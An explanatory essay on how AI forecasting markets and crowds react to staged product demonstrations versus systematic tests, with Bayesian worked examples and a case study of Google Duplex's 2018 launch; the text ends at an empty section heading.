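# How forecasting crowds respond to staged AI demonstrations and to systematic tests

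## Demonstrations, tests and the forecasts that record how crowds respond

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket combine many people's estimates of how likely an event is into one continually updated figure. AI launches can move these figures. In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the model appeared to comment live on a person's drawings and games. Google later acknowledged that it had edited the footage and prompted the model with still images and text. On Manifold, the probability that Gemini would prove better than OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from about 80% before the launch to about 60% soon afterwards.

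The general question is whether forecasting crowds *over-update* on *staged demonstrations*, compared with *systematic evidence*. A crowd over-updates when it moves its forecast further than the evidence warrants, so that later moves tend to reverse it. In a staged demonstration, the presenters choose the tasks, takes or editing. Systematic evidence consists of results on a task set fixed in advance, with failures counted as well as successes. The Gemini price fell on a launch whose video impressed a great many viewers, which is some reason not to assume the answer.

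### What each kind of evidence can establish

A live demonstration shows that the system did the task at least once, provided nobody was secretly helping it. The presenters chose the task and could rehearse it, so the demonstration is only weak evidence of how often the system succeeds. It is still some evidence, because a failure on stage is hard to take back and a company that takes that risk has probably seen the system succeed fairly often beforehand.

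An edited video removes that risk. Cuts can hide waiting time, failed attempts and human help, so a viewer cannot always be sure that the task happened even once as shown. Selected samples, such as a page of generated pictures, are stronger evidence on this point because each one is a complete output of the system, but they do not show how many attempts were made. Showing the best of several attempts without saying how many there were is *cherry-picking*. A system that succeeds one time in fifty can fill a gallery with successes if it is run enough times.

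A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule. A developer's own benchmark score gives a success rate and, if rival systems took the same test under the same conditions, a comparison. But the developer decides which benchmarks to publish, how many tries the model gets at each item and what instructions it receives, and the test questions may have circulated online and ended up in the training data. All of this can raise a score even if the developer reports it accurately.

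An *independent test* is run by people who neither built the system nor sell it, so they lack the motive to make it look good. Such tests are often small and late. Ten successes in twenty tasks are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and twenty tasks picked by a sceptic can be as unrepresentative as three picked by the company. Testers who must wait for public access may also test a different version from the one shown at the launch.

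### How the platforms produce a number

Metaculus users submit forecasts rather than trade. Each user enters a probability, or a probability distribution over dates if the question asks when something will happen, and can revise it until the question closes. The site publishes the *community prediction*, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Using a median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts, and the weighting lets the figure follow changes in opinion. The figure can also move when nobody changes their mind. In an example from the site, three forecasters stand at 80%, 60% and 20%. When the one at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50%.

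According to forecasters who have studied the site's data, the site numbers each user's latest forecast from 1 (oldest) to N (newest) and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. Their rule of thumb is that about √N new forecasts make a substantial difference. On a question with 1,700 forecasters, √N is about 41, and the newest 41 forecasts carry about 40% of the total weight. The newest 55 or so carry half. If 41 people joined a yes-or-no question of that size after a launch and all entered higher probabilities than everyone else, the median would rise to roughly the 83rd percentile of the older forecasts.

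Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* uses the label "time-weighted", but *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, says that the weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not the time between them. A year-old forecast may therefore keep nearly its full weight on a question that attracts few new ones, while in launch week a few dozen new forecasts can greatly reduce the weight of one made the day before. The people who forecast in launch week are probably not a fair sample of the whole crowd, since a launch draws those it impressed or annoyed.

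Manifold users trade with mana, a play currency that they cannot turn into cash. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens, so a *market price* of 0.75 implies a probability of 75%. Standing offers from other users fill an order first, and then an automated market maker, a formula that always sets a price and raises it as people buy, fills the rest. A purchase moves the price further when there is less mana in the pool, so one enthusiast can shift the probability a long way in a thin market, until someone thinks it worthwhile to bet against them. Traders can also sell before the outcome is known, so some of the buying on a launch day may be a bet on what other traders will do next. The market's creator resolves it, using their own judgement if they like, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Traders in a market on which of two models is "better" may therefore be partly forecasting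 the creator's impression.

Polymarket uses real money and an order book, in which every buyer needs a counterparty. The site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. With a bid of $0.34 and an offer of $0.40, it shows 37%. If the gap is wider than $0.10, it shows the last trade price instead. The displayed figure can therefore change without a new trade. If the bidder at $0.34 cancels and the next bid is $0.28, the gap becomes $0.12 and the site switches to the last trade price, which may be hours old. Real money gives people a stronger reason to correct a bad price, but a large order can still move the price when few offers are available to match it.

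Many markets on which company has the best model depend on Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a website where a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess, where a model with a lead of d points wins about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the decided votes. A ten-point lead means winning about 51.4% of them, so visitors can prefer the top model only slightly to the second. The ratings reflect a model's bad answers as well as its good ones, and hiding the models' names keeps brands from influencing the votes. However, the site has no fixed set of tasks, and its ratings measure which answers visitors prefer, which may not be the correct ones.

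Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* pays out on whichever company is first on that leaderboard at the time of the check. The last tie-breaker is alphabetical order, which would put Google ahead of xAI. For a similar market a year earlier, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December*, the check was at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2025, with "style control" on, an adjustment that discounts the advantage of long or heavily formatted answers. Written rules like these, which settle a question, are called *resolution criteria*. A launch video is relevant to such a market only to the extent that it helps predict the leaderboard votes at the time of the check.

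### The weakly general AI question

Writing under a first name only, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users for a date, and some 1,700 of them have answered. The original text, under the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required one system to pass four tests:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person.
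- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The items turn on an ambiguous pronoun: in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
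- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", meaning that it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or report its progress during the game. This rules out a system that merely combines four specialist programs.

Some of these conditions fit current AI development poorly. Developers rarely publish their training data in enough detail for an outsider to count the SAT exams in it. Companies train their chatbots to say that they are machines, which would count against them in a Turing test, and few laboratories have a commercial reason to spend time on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether anyone chooses to build and test a system that meets the conditions.

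A direct demonstration can settle the question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet the criteria. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority. A company could therefore in principle settle the question with a press release, which gives forecasters at least one reason to take launch events seriously.

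### Reading a move after a launch

A jump in a forecast on launch day may be justified. For example, a market might give a company a 50% chance of leading at the end of the year because traders think its next model is equally likely to be strong, which would raise their estimate to 70%, or weak, which would lower it to 30%. The price should then move by 20 points when they find out which it is. The move would be a mistake if someone could have predicted its direction from public information.

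If crowds habitually overreact to demonstrations, the price should tend to drift back afterwards, and a trader could profit by betting against the initial move. One test compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty it removes. The uncertainty in a probability p can be measured as p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the squared changes in p add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty over the same period. A forecast that goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50% has squared changes of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 but has removed no uncertainty. One such path doesn't prove error, because real news can arrive in both directions. If movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty on average over many launches, that would be evidence of error, but a few careless traders in a thin market can produce the same excess even if they don't overreact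 to demonstrations in particular.

Another sign is a gap between the crowd and its best forecasters. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which it said gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 1. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score (the average squared error, lower being better) of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community forecast. The gap was wider in its artificial intelligence category, where the site's track-record page in early 2023 listed 0.168 against 0.237. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The category had only about fifty resolved questions, so the gap is suggestive at most.

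A handful of top forecasters is a less reliable yardstick than the whole crowd. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared the crowd with its best 5 to 30 members, and the small group almost always did worse on average. On questions with more than 200 forecasters, the small group did not even beat the rest of the crowd. Small groups' forecasts also go out of date. If the crowd's forecast changes after a launch and the top forecasters do not update theirs, they may disagree with the change or may not have logged in. Metaculus retired the weighted figure in November 2024, which makes it harder to compare the crowd with its best forecasters for later launches.

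Another useful check is whether a change in the forecast relates to the question's resolution criteria. None of the four tests in the weakly general AI question involves making films, so a jump in that forecast after the release of a video generator would look suspicious. The jump could still be defensible, because a forecaster may take the video as a sign that the whole field is moving faster than expected and bring every date forward a little. The larger the jump, the harder it is to justify this way. The check is more informative for a market that a leaderboard settles on a stated day, because there are fewer indirect ways for a video to bear on the outcome.

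### Why daily histories matter

All of these checks require a forecast from just before the launch, another from after it but before any correction, and a third from after the correction is widely known. Doubts about the Gemini video spread within about two days, so a weekly record would show the responses to the launch and to the doubts as a single change in the forecast.

Where the full history is missing, stored copies of a question page are the usual substitute, and they can mislead badly. These are five copies of the weakly general AI question, by the date on which an archive or search tool stored them:

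| Copy | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | 1,516 | 12 November 2027 |
| Anthony, about 30 October 2025 | about 1,700 | 17 October 2027 |

The September copy is almost certainly an old page that somebody stored late, since it lists fewer forecasters than the February copy. The shift it shows, with the median moving nearly seven months later within weeks, therefore almost certainly didn't happen in that form in September, even though someone could surely find a disappointing launch to explain it.

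The February and October copies are misleading in the opposite way. Their medians are only four days apart, although the date moved half a year earlier and back again in between. The move back happened at some point in the two months after 31 August, but the copies don't show exactly when. Part of it may not be a response to news. In the August copy, the crowd gave a one-in-four chance that such a system would arrive before 9 January 2026, and every week that passed without one gave forecasters a reason to move some of that probability to later dates.

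## How far a selected demonstration should move a forecast

Judging whether a forecast moved too far after a launch requires knowing roughly how far it should have moved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides an answer, but that answer depends heavily on how the presenters chose what to show.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

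In an invented example, a new system is either strong and succeeds on 80% of attempts at some kind of task, or weak and succeeds on 10%. Before the launch, a forecaster gives it a 20% chance of being strong.

### One success, with and without selection

Suppose the company runs the system once, in public, and it succeeds. A strong system would succeed 80% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds that the system is strong rise from 1:4 to 2:1, which moves the forecast from 20% to 67%.

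Now suppose the company makes 20 attempts in private and shows the best one. The footage could be identical to that of a single attempt, but the audience now sees a success if at least one of the 20 worked. A strong system will almost certainly produce one. A weak system fails all 20 times with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so it produces at least one success 88% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.88, or about 1.14, so the forecast should rise from 20% to 22%.

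| Attempts made, best one shown | Likelihood ratio | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 67% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 56% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 22% |
| 50 | 1.01 | 20% |

When only the best of several attempts is shown, the first few extra attempts account for much of the demonstration's lost value as evidence. A leaderboard score loses value in a similar way when a developer submits many versions of a model and publicises only the best score.

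Viewers usually don't know how many attempts were made. If a forecaster thinks one attempt and 20 attempts are equally likely, the chance of seeing a success is 90% with a strong system and 49% with a weak one. That ratio of about 1.8 raises the forecast to about 32%. This is much closer to the forecast for 20 attempts than to the forecast for one, because a weak system is almost nine times as likely to produce a success in 20 attempts as in one.

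Fakery also weakens the evidence, because a fake looks like a success whichever kind of system the company has. Suppose the company made only one take, but there is a 30% chance that it faked the result, for instance by having a person do the work off camera. The probability of seeing a success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 for a strong system and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 for a weak one. The ratio is about 2.3, and the forecast rises to 37%. A harder task would not help much, because the ratio could not exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, even if a weak system had no chance of doing it. A more spectacular feat may also make viewers more suspicious.

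### Twenty tasks fixed in advance

Suppose instead that an outsider fixes 20 tasks in advance, runs the system once on each, and reports 3 successes and 17 failures. (Answer.AI, an AI research company, ran a trial of this size on the coding agent Devin.) A strong system produces any particular sequence of 3 successes and 17 failures with probability 0.8³ × 0.2^17, and a weak one with probability 0.1³ × 0.9^17. The second probability is about 250 million times the first, so the forecaster's 20% probability that the system is strong should fall to about one in a billion.

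A company with the same record could show only the three successes and mention that it had made 20 attempts. Viewers would then know that there were at least three successes. A strong system is nearly certain to manage that, and a weak one does so 32% of the time, so the ratio is about 3.1 and the forecast should rise to 44%. The same 20 attempts can therefore more than double the forecast or almost eliminate it, depending on whether viewers learn about the failures. (A suspicious viewer might reason that the company would have shown a fourth success if it had one. Economists have studied that inference closely, and it comes up again below.)

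The one-in-a-billion figure isn't credible because it assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that once we know how strong the system is, failing one task doesn't make failing the next more likely. Real tasks share causes of failure. An agent that cannot log in to websites will fail every task that requires a login, and a tester who works mostly in one programming language will tend to choose tasks in that language.

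Suppose there is a 5% chance that some shared problem of this kind would reduce even a strong system to 10%. A strong system would then produce the poor record at least one-twentieth as often as a weak one, so the likelihood ratio against it could not exceed 20. At that maximum, the forecast falls from 20% to a little over 1%. Doubts about the test limit the strength of evidence from a bad result, much as doubts about fakery do for a good one. But a ratio of 20 is far stronger evidence than the 1.14 from the best of 20 attempts.

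*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will move their forecasts too far after a selected demonstration and not far enough after a fixed set of tests.

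### Whether a system can do a task at all

The arithmetic changes if the rival hypothesis is that the system can never do the task. That hypothesis gives a success a probability of zero, so one genuine success refutes it, whether it came on the first attempt or the thousandth. The remaining uncertainty is whether the success was genuine. With a 30% chance of fakery, the ratio is again at most 3.3, and a forecaster who began at 20% should not go above about 45%.

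Demonstrations are therefore better evidence that a capability exists than that it is reliable. They can rule out the claim that a system never succeeds, but a selected success is weak evidence against the claim that it rarely does. Suppose one system succeeds in 80% of attempts and another in one of a thousand. A single unselected success favours the stronger system by 800 to 1. The best of a thousand attempts favours it by only about 1.6 to 1, because the weaker system would produce at least one success 63% of the time.

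Completing a long task depends on both whether the system can do each step and how reliably it does so. If a job has 50 steps and the system gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job about 8% of the time. A genuine clip can prove that one step is possible, but it is weak evidence about the whole job, which makes it hard to forecast from short clips whether AI will make a whole film. A system that succeeds at a rehearsed task may also fail at a slightly different one, particularly if the rehearsed task was in its training data.

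### What silence about failures is worth

A company that made 20 attempts knows how many failed and could publish the number. One argument from economics is that viewers should treat its silence as bad news.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, cannot lie about it, and can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven".

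The same reasoning applies to launches. Suppose that equal numbers of developers have systems with success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, and that none of them publish their rates. Viewers expect 50% from each. The developers at 90% gain by publishing, so they do, and the average among the silent developers falls to 30%. The developers at 50% then gain by publishing too. In the end only the developers at 10% stay silent, so viewers can infer from a developer's silence that its rate is 10%.

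Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. In equilibrium, where the buyer takes the salesman's motives into account, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom also considered a case closer to a launch video, in which the buyer can take in only some of the available observations. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A time limit is a fair excuse for leaving out footage of failures but a poor one for leaving out the success rate, which fits in a caption.

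However, the buyer in these models can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom mentions but does not explore the case in which the buyer cannot verify how many observations the salesman has. Viewers of a launch video usually cannot verify this either.

The argument also requires that buyers can easily check sellers' claims. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later article, restates this condition as antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers' disclosures truthful. A success rate is hard to police this way because it depends on the tasks, and a company can choose tasks that produce an honest count of 90%. Grossman's example of a claim too vague to verify is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A claim to have the most capable AI model has much the same problem.

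A company may also be silent because it never measured the rate. Suppose half of all companies measure it, whether their systems are strong or weak, and only those that find a high rate publish it. If 20 of 100 launches involve strong systems, 10 of those companies publish, which leaves 90 silent companies, 10 of them with strong systems. Silence should then lower the forecast from 20% to about 11%, whereas the apple argument would lower it to zero. If companies don't customarily publish failure rates, silence is even weaker evidence. When all the companies with weak systems and 90% of those with strong ones keep quiet, silence lowers the forecast only to about 18%.

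Some sellers choose not to announce good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied audiences that already know something about the sender. Among senders with good news, the worst has the most to gain from announcing it, so an announcement can make a sender look bad. Having a third party announce the news can solve this problem, which gives a good company one reason to prefer an independent test. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be safest for a seller who is unsure what the audience wants. They also cite research showing that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings.

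When buyers cannot verify quality, Grossman suggests looking at what the seller is willing to guarantee. A lawyer who cannot easily prove his skill can offer to charge $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. A company that lets the public use its system on launch day takes a similar risk, since users will find the failures and post them. Immediate access is therefore some evidence of quality, even before anyone has finished testing.

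### Changes of mind that one can foresee

Forecasters often know weeks ahead that a launch is coming and that its video will probably be impressive. If they can already guess how the video will affect their forecasts, they may reasonably ask why they should wait to see it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, examines this problem in estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. He had noticed that people became much more worried each time a better model came out, even when they had expected the improvement. He argues that someone who can foresee such a change of mind should make it now.

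Forecasters can sometimes predict the direction in which their forecasts will probably move. Carlsmith imagines someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their forecast today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It will probably rise, but by only 8 points, against a possible fall of 32 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out. It would be a mistake to say 10% today because GPT-6 is still an abstraction, and then jump to 50% after seeing it.

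A forecaster should therefore never see more than a 1 in *x* chance of their probability rising to *x* times its present value. Someone at 5% should give themselves at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith, who published an estimate of 5% in 2021 and more than doubled it soon afterwards, applies this rule to himself. The same logic applies to a market price. If a market stands at 10% and traders think it has an even chance of reaching 30% after a launch, its expected later price is at least 15%, so they should buy now.

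One of Carlsmith's examples is close to a product demonstration. In April 2023 he came across a paper in which 25 AI characters in a simulated world resembling the computer game *The Sims* organised a Valentine's Day party. He then felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would someday see something like this, so seeing it made the idea vivid but taught him little that he didn't already expect.

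The argument assumes that the later opinion will be better than the present one. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once he is on the plane, but should not adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have more data by then. A heavily selected video gives the viewer very little data, so this reason mostly does not apply. A forecaster who expects such a video to strongly impress him should plan to discount it, and has no reason to raise his forecast today.

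Some predictable drift in a forecast is also reasonable. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%, and it will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. A commenter on the essay gives the opposite case, a danger with a constant chance of striking each year until some final date, so that every quiet year lowers the remaining risk. Another commenter cites work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets, whose forecasts of interest rates seem to move in a predictable direction. According to the commenter, this can happen to anyone who is learning about something that changes slowly. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a warning sign,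 but it does not prove that the forecasters made a mistake.

Repeated swings in a forecast are harder to justify. Another commenter calculates that a rational forecaster at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is below half a percent.

### What the movement of a forecast can prove

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give the general test behind the comparison of squared changes with the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1−p). When a forecast moves from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's next forecast equals the present one on average, so this difference averages zero. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected total of the squared changes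 over the question's life is p(1−p), where p is the first forecast. That total is 0.25 for a question that starts at 50% and 0.16 for one that starts at 20%.

In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both land heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to zero, and her total movement is 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. Each case has a probability of one half, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. She makes no error in either case, yet her forecast moves five times as much in one as in the other, and in neither does it move by the average amount.

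One price path cannot normally settle whether a crowd overreacted. In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin measure a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes. They prove that, for a single path starting at 50%, a rational forecaster's total exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A market that goes from 50% to 80% after a launch and back again has a total of only 0.18, and even seven such round trips would total 1.26, below the cutoff. A single path can never prove that a forecaster moved too little, because a rational forecast may move towards the truth in tiny steps when the expected bad news fails to arrive.

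The test also can't detect a biased move that starts at 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero. If a market always jumped from 50% to 75% after a launch video, the jumps would pass the test, and only the later falls would show up as excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin think a direct check for reversals is probably more powerful for overreactions that people correct in the next period.

Either check needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb requires a total movement of at least 3 across the whole sample, which takes an average of 12 resolved questions if they start at 50%, and more if they start elsewhere. Random noise in the price is also a problem because it always adds movement. If a price wobbles around its proper value with a standard deviation of three percentage points, independently each day, the wobble adds about 0.18 in 100 days, as much as the move from 50% to 80% and back.

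The test does find differences with enough data. In the 2019 paper, more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events changed their forecasts about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people who overreacted on one question tended to overreact on others. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount after very rapid changes that looked like trading noise were excluded. Individual forecasters may therefore overreact while a busy market does not, but this is only weak evidence that a play-money market with a few dozen traders would avoid overreacting.

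Testing forecasts of a date, such as those on the weakly general AI question, requires more information because dates have no natural scale like the 0-to-1 scale for probabilities. A two-year swing may be large or small depending on how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin show that the test still works if one knows the forecast's variance, a measure of its spread, but it applies to the mean date, and Metaculus displays a median. A median can move predictably even when the forecaster makes no error. For example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance to 2027 and a 40% chance to 2040 has a median of 2027, which can only stay the same or move later.

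## Google Duplex, May 2018

Google Duplex is a system that phones businesses and talks to their staff in a synthetic voice. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced it on 8 May 2018 at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, by playing recordings of two calls. In the first, Duplex booked a haircut at what Pichai called "a real salon". In the second, it asked a restaurant for a table, and the woman who answered said customers could just walk in at that time. Duplex hesitated and said "um" like a person, and it did not say it was a machine in either call.

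The recordings appeared to show a computer handling ordinary phone conversations, including one that didn't go to plan. TOP500's *Did Google AI Just Pass the Turing Test?* (2018) called the demonstration "kind of mind-blowing" and described almost forgetting that one of the speakers was a computer. But Google chose which calls to play and did not disclose how many it chose from, so the recordings were weak evidence of how often Duplex succeeded.

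### What Google claimed at the launch

*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), a technical post that Google published the same day, made narrower claims than the recordings suggested. Duplex could converse only in "closed domains", meaning subjects narrow enough for its developers to explore in depth, and only after extensive training in each one. Google planned to test it that summer on calls to reserve restaurant tables, book hair appointments and ask about holiday opening hours. Scientific American pointed out that Duplex could not call a dentist or a nail salon, because each kind of call needed its own programming.

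During a call, speech recognition software transcribed the other person's words. A neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations then produced a reply based on the transcript, features of the audio, the conversation so far and details of the task, such as the service the customer wanted. A speech synthesiser read the reply aloud. The "ums" covered joins between pieces of synthetic speech or gave the system time to process. After a simple "hello?", when people expect an immediate answer, Duplex switched to faster, less reliable models and could respond in under a tenth of a second. Much of what made the recordings impressive was therefore the engineering of the voice and its timing, which is separate from understanding what the other person wants.

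Leviathan and Matias wrote that Duplex completed "the majority of its tasks" without human involvement. When it detected a task it could not complete, it signalled to a human operator, who could take over. Pichai had not mentioned these operators when he played the recordings, but the post describing them was available on launch day. The post did not say how often the operators had to step in, and "the majority" could mean 51% or 99%.

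### Doubts about the recordings

Nine days after the launch, Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) questioned whether the calls were genuine. Neither business in the recordings gave its name when answering the phone. Axios called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one gave its name immediately. The recordings also seemed to have no background noise, though Axios heard some at most of the businesses it called. Neither business in the recordings asked for the customer's phone number or other contact details.

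Axios asked Google to name the two businesses and offered a written promise not to identify them publicly. A spokeswoman declined. Axios also asked whether Google had edited the calls, even just to cut out the names. She said she would check, but Axios had received no answer when it ran the story.

The missing names are unlikely to be due to chance. If 24 out of 24 businesses give their names, the share that don't is probably below about 12%. The chance that two businesses would both leave them out is then below about 1.4%, assuming that Google called businesses similar to the ones Axios called. But the names would be missing whether Google staged the calls or cut the names to protect the businesses. The other two clues are weaker, because some of the businesses Axios called were quiet too, and the restaurant didn't take a booking, so it had no reason to ask for contact details.

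Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* soon offered an explanation for the missing names. A person familiar with the matter said Google had edited some of the recordings to protect the identity of the businesses. A Google spokesman declined to comment. The evidence of editing is this one unnamed source's account, which fits what Axios heard. This account doesn't establish which recordings Google edited or whether it removed anything other than names. No evidence emerged beyond the clues Axios had listed to support the suspicion that Google had staged the calls with businesses that knew what was coming.

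A second restaurant, which was not in Pichai's demonstration, caused some confusion. Google's technical post included a photograph of two of its engineers eating a meal that Duplex had booked. Gruber (2018), a technology blogger, asked his Twitter followers where it was taken, and 22 minutes later a reader identified Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, California, from a neighbouring restaurant's sign reflected in a picture frame. An employee told the news site Mashable that Duplex had made the booking and that Google had not warned the restaurant. He also told PhoneArena (*Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?*) that Google had promised to keep the restaurant's name private, which supports the innocent explanation for the editing.

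Hong's Gourmet could not have been the restaurant in Pichai's demonstration, although PhoneArena took it to be. Gruber pointed out that the restaurant call Pichai played ended without a reservation. The employee's account is some evidence that Duplex could book a table at a restaurant that was not expecting its call, but it does not verify either call Pichai played.

### Reporters answer the phone

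In late June, Google let reporters play restaurant staff and take calls from Duplex at a hummus restaurant in Mountain View, California, and a Thai restaurant in New York. In New York, the reporter who wrote Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service* asked the caller whether it was a human or a computer. It replied that it was an automated service and continued with the booking.

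Duplex could not handle some other calls without a human operator. According to Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, an Associated Press reporter objected to being recorded, and Duplex said that it would call back on an unrecorded line. A human operator called back a few minutes later instead and completed the booking. According to Fortune's *Data Sheet—Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* (2018), Duplex also passed a Wired reporter to an operator when she asked whether the diners had allergies or needed a high chair.

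The trials made it hard to argue that Duplex was fake. Google chose the restaurants and the task and did not allow reporters to share audio or video of the calls, so these weren't independent tests, and there were too few of them to give a success rate. But the reporters, unlike the audience at Google I/O, could choose what to say, and they found some of the system's limits by asking ordinary questions.

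Google's first figure for Duplex's success rate came from Scott Huffman, a vice president of engineering, who told reporters that the system completed about four out of five calls without human help. He added that people had hung up on an early version with a less natural voice, and that the success rate rose as the voice improved. The natural voice in the recordings was therefore some evidence of reliability, although it would not help Duplex answer a question about allergies.

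### The release and the 2019 figures

Google released Duplex gradually. In October 2018, it told restaurants in New York, Atlanta, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area to expect calls from the following month (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Warns They Will Test Google Assistant's Duplex Next Month*, 2018). By 6 March 2019, owners of Google's Pixel phones could use it in 43 states, and iPhones and other Android phones were due to follow within weeks (Newcomb, *Google's AI Assistant Wants to Make Restaurant Reservations For You*, 2019). Anyone who thought the demonstration was fake and therefore predicted no product would have been wrong about the product.

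The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (22 May 2019) gave the most detailed figures. Google told the newspaper that humans started about 25% of Duplex calls, and that about 15% of the calls started by the automated system needed a human at some point. The system therefore completed about 64% of all calls alone (0.75 × 0.85), and a person took part in the other 36%. Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) summarized the figures without saying that the 15% applied only to the automated calls, so a reader could easily have added the two and arrived at 40%.

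It is unclear whether Duplex had become more or less reliable since Huffman gave his figure of four out of five. The comparable figure had risen from 80% to 85% if he was counting only calls that the system began, but had fallen to 64% if he was counting all requests. Human involvement is also an imperfect measure of failure. Google said that it sometimes used a person because it wasn't sure that a restaurant took reservations or suspected that the user was a spammer. The figures also don't measure how many calls ended in a booking.

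In their own test, the newspaper's reporters tried Duplex more than a dozen times and obtained four reservations, three of them through human callers. If 36% of calls involve a person, a set of four calls will include at least three of these about one time in seven, so this result does not contradict Google's figures. Two of the three reservations were at the same restaurant, and Google said it might have lacked signals that this restaurant took reservations.

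The one automated booking went about as well as the calls Pichai had played. The manager repeatedly asked for the date and the size of the party, and Duplex repeated them each time. When he asked whether there would be children, it answered that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. A convincing voice had become poor evidence of whether a caller was a machine. A waiter at another restaurant described his caller as "perfectly human", and Google later confirmed that the caller was a person.

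Some calls failed for reasons that a demonstration of the voice could not have revealed. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *One Year Later, Restaurants Are Still Confused by Google Duplex*, many restaurant employees ignored calls that didn't display a person's name, because they assumed the calls were spam.

### Forecasts of telephone work

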